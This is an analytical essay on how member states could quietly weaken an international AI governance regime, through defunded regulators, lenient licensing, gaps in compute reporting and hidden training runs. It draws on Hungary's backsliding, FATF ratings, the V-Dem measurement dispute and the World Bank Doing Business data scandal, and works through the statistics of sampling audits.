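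Governments may respond to monitoring by neglecting the duties that are harder to measure. Bermeo reports that blatant fraud on election day declined as politicians turned to subtler methods, such as keeping opponents off the ballot months earlier. Several scholars attribute the change to better election monitoring, which made open fraud riskier. Judith Kelley, who studies election monitors, rejects that explanation but agrees that most manipulation now happens before election day. If better monitoring did cause the change, good monitoring of data centres would push a reluctant government towards lenient licensing and weak enforcement. A regime should then expect compliance with its best-measured duties to look good even while compliance with the others declines.

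### Neglect is not a plan

Orbán wanted to stay in power, and each of his changes served that aim. A government that lets its AI regulator decline may only want to save money or avoid conflict with a large employer. That would not count as rule-of-law backsliding under Scheppele and Pech's definition, which requires a deliberate plan.

Careless cuts are scattered and may leave the most important checks alone, whereas a government with a plan chooses changes that reinforce one another, as Hungary's did with its election rules. A neglectful government also has less reason to refuse help, so the money and advice that Chayes and Chayes recommend could work on it, though they would have been wasted on Orbán.

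On the other hand, the motives for backsliding on AI may outlast a change of government. Magyar had a strong reason to undo rules that Orbán had written to keep his opponents out of power. A new government has no such reason to be stricter with a leading AI firm, because it inherits the same jobs, tax revenue and foreign rivals. Backsliding on AI could therefore be less organised than Hungary's and still last longer. The premise about motive is plausible for some governments, but it implies that they would more often drift away from the regime's rules than sabotage them.

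### Keeping a hold on members

The EU had its greatest influence over Hungary and Poland before they joined, when it could still refuse them membership. It later withheld funds from both, but it had already granted the biggest reward. An AI regime could keep its leverage after states join. Under the IAIO design, a state would need a certificate each year to sell AI products abroad and buy chips, so the fourth premise is false for most members.

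It is closer to true for the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and own most of the world's AI compute. China has less control over its chip supply but has a very large market of its own. The regime would therefore have the least leverage over the United States and China, the two members whose backsliding would matter most.

Even strong leverage is hard to use against small steps. Cutting off a country's chips would be out of proportion to five unfilled posts, and each further vacancy would look just as minor. Members would also disagree about when the decline had become serious, much as oppositions do in Haggard and Kaufman's account. A regime could reduce this problem by agreeing on mild penalties in advance, such as extra inspections for any member that lost a fifth of its technical staff. It could then respond without having to prove that the member had planned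 the decline or wait for the damage to become obvious.

### Erosion may be too slow to matter

Scheppele estimates that the pretence of constitutional government lasts a bit more than a decade after such reforms begin. AI develops much faster. At the growth rate Emberson reports, the world's AI computing capacity would multiply about 36-fold in the three years that Fidesz needed to take control of the Constitutional Court. A regulator that did not change in that time could fall far behind, even if the government took none of the small steps that experts on Hungary would look for.

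Speed also makes a single breach more dangerous. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days, while a regulator might take years to decay. A hidden run is the form of backsliding that least resembles Hungary's, yet it could do the most damage first. A regime that prepared only for the kind of erosion seen in courts would monitor budgets and appointments and could miss the run.

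## What outsiders could observe, prove and attribute to the state

Other members could easily spot a cut to a regulator's budget if the budget is published, but the cut may not break any rule, because a treaty is unlikely to say how much a regulator must spend. A hidden training run could go unnoticed for years, but it breaks a numerical limit, so the government would struggle to dispute the violation once other members had the logs.

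### Three tasks

To hold a government responsible, other members must notice a sign that something is wrong, establish that a duty was breached, and attribute the breach to the state and not only to a firm.

| Form of backsliding | Noticing a sign | Establishing a breach | Attributing it to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed-out regulator | Easy: budgets and vacancies are often public | Hard: staff can leave without supervision getting worse | Easy: the government funds and staffs the regulator |
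| Licensing that serves firms | Hard: a lenient licence looks like any other | Hard: experts can disagree about what a test showed | Easy: officials sign the licences |
| Weaker compute reports | Easy for large gaps, hard for small ones | Fairly hard: late deliveries and broken chips also cause gaps | Fairly hard: a firm may have misled the regulator |
| Undeclared training runs | Hard at small sites, which satellites mostly miss | Easy: the logs show the size of the run | Easy at a government site, hard if a firm did it and officials deny knowing |
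| Rules left unenforced | Easy if international inspectors find the breaches, hard otherwise | Hard: any single case may have deserved to be dropped | Easy: the people who drop cases are officials |

The hardest of the three tasks limits how much improving the other two can help. Suppose other members notice 90% of harmful budget cuts, can prove a breach in 20% of the cases they notice, and can attribute 95% of the breaches they prove to the state. They would complete all three tasks about 17% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95). Perfect monitoring of budgets would raise that only to 19%, but doubling the chance of proof would raise it to 34%. For a firm's hidden run, the chances might be 20% for noticing it, 95% for proof and 60% for attribution, or about 11% overall, and finding more runs would help most. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning holds whenever one task is much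 harder than the others.

A regime can make breaches easier to prove by writing duties that people can check. Shih and colleagues examine how governance goals for AI could become "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a duty to employ at least one evaluation engineer for every two licensed developers leaves much less to argue about than a duty to "maintain adequate supervision". An unfilled post could then itself be a breach, although a government could meet the number with unqualified people. Daley adds that members should agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Otherwise they would have to settle both questions during a dispute.

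The regime also has to decide who must prove what. In reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a country counts as compliant only if it can prove its compliance to the other members, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. That rule would suit the supervision of AI firms, because a working regulator has test results and correspondence to show. It would be unfair to apply it to hidden training runs, because no government can prove that there is no secret data centre anywhere on its territory.

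Attribution is hardest when a private firm breaks the rules. International law generally treats what officials do in their official role as the state's own conduct, even if they exceed their instructions. It treats a firm's conduct that way only in special cases, such as when the state directed or controlled it. But a state can be responsible for its own failure to do what a treaty requires. If a firm trained a model secretly, other members could try to show that officials ordered the run, knew about it, or neglected the search they had promised to make. The best evidence would often be dates, such as when an employee first warned the regulator and when somebody acted on the warning.

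A formal notice would make it easier to attribute responsibility to the state. Suppose the international body tells a government about a suspected run and the government has done nothing 30 days later. The run may still be the firm's doing, but the government can no longer say it did not know, and it is responsible for failing to act since the notice.

### Samples and baselines

Auditors need a fixed baseline to tell whether a regulator's work has declined. Suppose they find that the regulator handles 72% of its files properly, meaning that it checks firms' tests, answers incident reports and follows up on faults. That is a decline if the rate was 80% when the regime began, but an improvement if it was 65%. If auditors compare each year only with the one before, a fall of two points a year may never look serious, although it adds up to 20 points in a decade.

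Auditors would rarely have time to read every file, so they would take a random sample. If a regulator mishandles 5% of its files, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one mishandled file (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If the regulator mishandles only 1% of its files, the auditors would need a sample of about 300 for the same 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that auditors choose from a complete list and recognise every mistake. If they recognised only half of the mishandled files, a sample of 60 would reveal a problem 78% of the time. If the regulator picked the files, the auditors might never find one.

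A single mishandled file shows that a regulator makes mistakes, as every regulator does, but it is harder to prove that the regulator has got worse. Suppose auditors know that a regulator's baseline rate of proper handling is 80%, and they check 25 files a year. The standard error, which measures how far a sample typically strays from the true rate by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25) = 0.08, or eight points. A drop to 72% is one standard error, so auditors could not tell it from chance in a single year. A regulator that had not changed would still score 72% or lower in 22% of years, so in a regime with 40 such members, about nine would appear to have slipped in any given year.

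With 100 files, the standard error would be four points, and an unchanged regulator would score 72% or lower only about 3% of the time. Reading that many files everywhere every year would be expensive, so a regime could start with 25 and read another 75 wherever the first result was poor. An eight-point fall would justify reading more files, but not imposing a penalty.

Gradual declines take longer to confirm than sudden ones. Suppose the true share of files a regulator handles properly falls by two percentage points a year from 80%, and auditors average all their results since the baseline. If they check 25 files a year, the average would typically take six years to fall two standard errors below 80%. By then the regulator would be mishandling 32% of its files instead of 20%. Checking 100 files a year would shorten the wait only to four years.

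### Good laws and weaker results

Auditors also have to decide what to rate. The FATF rates countries separately on 40 recommendations about laws and institutions and on 11 results, such as confiscating the proceeds of crime. Its *Handout 5th Round Methodology* says sound laws are important but puts more weight on whether they deliver results.

The table shows how many ratings fell in the top two of four grades for the first seven countries reviewed in the current round. It is based on FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, updated on 26 May 2026.

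| Country | Good ratings for laws (of 40) | Good ratings for results (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| **All seven** | **261 of 280 (93%)** | **43 of 77 (56%)** |

Austria and Latvia do equally well on their laws, but Latvia gets good ratings for ten results and Austria for three. A stricter pass mark for results does not seem to explain the gap, because a good rating for laws allows only minor shortcomings, while a good rating for a result allows "moderate improvements" to still be needed.

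Seven countries are a small group, and the FATF has since adopted reviews of Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026). But an earlier and much larger comparison, FATF (2022), also found that far more countries had satisfactory laws (76%, up from 36% in 2012) than supervised firms effectively (10%). The FATF criticised many countries for a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

In the newer ratings, the quality of supervision also seems to depend on whom a regulator supervises. Six of the seven countries get a good rating for supervising banks and other financial firms. Only Singapore gets one for supervising the non-financial sector, which includes estate agents, lawyers and accountants. An AI regulator might likewise supervise three large developers well but hundreds of small data centres badly.

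Ratings can also go out of date. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering*, the FATF's follow-up reports updated countries' ratings for laws but not for results. Among 113 jurisdictions with such reports, compliance on laws rose by an average of 12 percentage points. A country could therefore have earned better marks for its laws while its supervision got worse. In the current round, countries receive a list of recommended actions with deadlines, and the FATF has promised follow-up focused on results.

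A regime's average score can fall because weaker members join. The Basel Institute on Governance describes effectiveness as falling worldwide because the average score for results dropped from 30% in 2021 to 28% in 2024. But the number of jurisdictions with a score grew from 115 to 178 over that period, and the FATF did not re-rate the earlier ones. If the 63 newly scored jurisdictions averaged about 24%, they would account for the whole drop without a decline in any country. An AI regime that admits new members should therefore also track the average for a fixed group.

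Like ICAO's audit score, an index that combines many ratings can hide a real decline. The Basel AML Index, which rates jurisdictions' money-laundering risk from 0 to 10, normally gives judicial independence a weight of 3.33%, so a fall from the best possible rating to the worst on that measure would worsen a country's overall score by only a third of a point. Boguslavska (2025) warns in *Basel AML Index 2025* against superficial comparisons of countries' overall scores.

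### Counting events or asking experts

Ratings of results usually depend on somebody's judgment, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust it. Ratings by V-Dem, a research project that surveys experts on each country, are part of the reason many believe that democracy has declined around the world. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, by Little and Meng, looked instead at events that people can count with little judgment, and found little sign of a global decline over the past decade.

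Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winning margins have not grown. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered.

Little and Meng suggest that growing news coverage of backsliding may have made experts stricter everywhere, lowering scores even where nothing had changed. They accept that Hungary and Venezuela did backslide. They cannot rule out that leaders have turned to subtler methods that simple counts miss, but they think anyone who claims such a global decline has to provide stronger evidence.

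Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend the expert ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Several of them help run V-Dem, so they have a stake in the answer, but they also tested for bias. Experts who had become more pessimistic should have lowered their own earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4% changed any, and those who did were not consistently more negative. General pessimism should also have lowered scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's main index clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100.

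The evidence from revisions is weaker than it looks, because busy experts may not reopen old answers even if their standards have changed. The uneven pattern across countries is more convincing. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct for the shift.

They also argue that counts can be biased. Researchers have looked for election fraud in the digits of reported vote totals, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once officials learn of the test, they can randomise the digits and pass. Counting also takes judgment, and in one widely used set of election data, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average.

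A third approach tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, proposes a way to map observable facts onto expert scores. An AI regime could similarly use counts of inspections and staff to predict the rating that experts will give a regulator, and ask them to explain any large difference between the prediction and their rating.

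The dispute is mainly about a worldwide average, but an AI regime would mostly judge individual members, which makes a shift in raters' standards easier to handle. Suppose a serious AI accident makes all raters stricter, and members' scores fall by five points on average while one member's falls by twelve. Stricter rating might explain five of those twelve points, but probably not the other seven. The comparison would fail if supervision were getting worse everywhere, because that would look the same as stricter rating.

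To check whether raters' standards had changed, a regime could mix old files with new ones, remove the dates, and have the current raters score them all. If they gave the old files lower marks than earlier raters had, standards would have become stricter. Since 2020, V-Dem has done something related by asking new experts to rate selected earlier years as well as recent ones.

An AI regime would need both counts and ratings, because raters' standards can drift and members can learn to game counts. For example, a regulator judged by its number of inspections could make hundreds of short, pointless visits. Raters who read a random sample of the inspection reports would expose this, provided they were free to record what they found.

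### Pressure on the scorers

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared about their rank. In October 2017, the final draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then trying to persuade its member governments, including China, to provide more capital.

The Bank later hired outside lawyers to investigate. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), senior managers pressed the team to improve China's result. Team leaders looked for data they could change with some justification, and altered three items. One concerned a Chinese law on secured transactions, about which experts disagreed. China's score rose by less than a point, enough to return it to 78th place. In 2019 the team also changed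 data for Saudi Arabia so that it would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

Machen and colleagues wrote that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, was directly involved in the efforts on China's ranking. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly and noted that governments often take a legitimate interest in their rank.

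The Bank's own auditors had already interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done it, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). They had not complained at the time because they feared retaliation. Five of the nine known irregularities went through all three stages of the team's review, which was meant to catch errors. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it would end *Doing Business*.

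The scorers of an AI regime would be at least as exposed to pressure. The United States and China would probably be among its largest funders and would have a lot to lose from a bad rating. If a certificate required 75 points and a member had 74.5, changing one doubtful judgment could save its firms' access to foreign markets. The China case suggests that scorers under pressure would change a judgment on which experts honestly disagreed, so an outsider who checked only that item might find nothing wrong.

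Some of the remedies proposed at the World Bank would suit an AI regime. Managers there planned to send any late change to everyone who had reviewed the draft, at least two weeks before publication, and to publish the reasons for scoring decisions. An AI regime could not publish reasons that revealed a developer's secrets, but it could show them to raters from several other members. It could also set the scorers' budget for several years at a time and let them complain to someone outside their management.

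### When the regulator is also the source

Honest scorers can still be wrong if they get their facts from a weak regulator. Under the design by Trager and colleagues, one national office might grant licences, collect compute reports, look for undeclared sites and open cases against firms. If that office weakens, the other four forms of backsliding become more likely and harder to notice.

The member's record may even seem to improve. Suppose firms commit 40 breaches in the regime's second year and the regulator finds 80% of them, so it reports 32. In the eighth year they commit 60, but the regulator finds only 30% and reports 18. Reported breaches have fallen by 44% while actual breaches have risen by half.

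Several reports from the same regulator also add less evidence than the same number from independent sources. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a member's supervision has broken down. A report comes back clean 90% of the time if supervision is sound and 50% of the time if it has broken down. Clean reports from five independent sources would lower the chance of a breakdown to 0.6%. If one regulator wrote all five and repeated the same mistake in each, they would count as only one report, and the chance would still be about 6%.

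The most valuable sources are therefore those the member does not control, such as exporters' shipping records, foreign re-tests of licensed models, international inspectors' own lists of breaches, and employees who can complain to someone other than the regulator.

Daley describes an arrangement that would rely less on national summaries. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would receive narrowly defined records or reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. National law would still impose the duty to keep the records, so a government could weaken that duty, but it could no longer make the figures look better by auditing them less carefully.

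Trager and colleagues propose a voluntary monitoring service for states without a capable regulator. A stricter regime could also require a member to accept the service for a year or two if its regulator's rating fell well below the baseline. Other members would then have a second source of information when they had most reason to doubt the regulator.

Whether a source is independent depends on which member it describes. Records held by American chip designers are a good check on most countries' reports but a weaker check on American reports, because the US government could press those companies to stay silent. To check American reports, other members would want delivery records from the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced chips.
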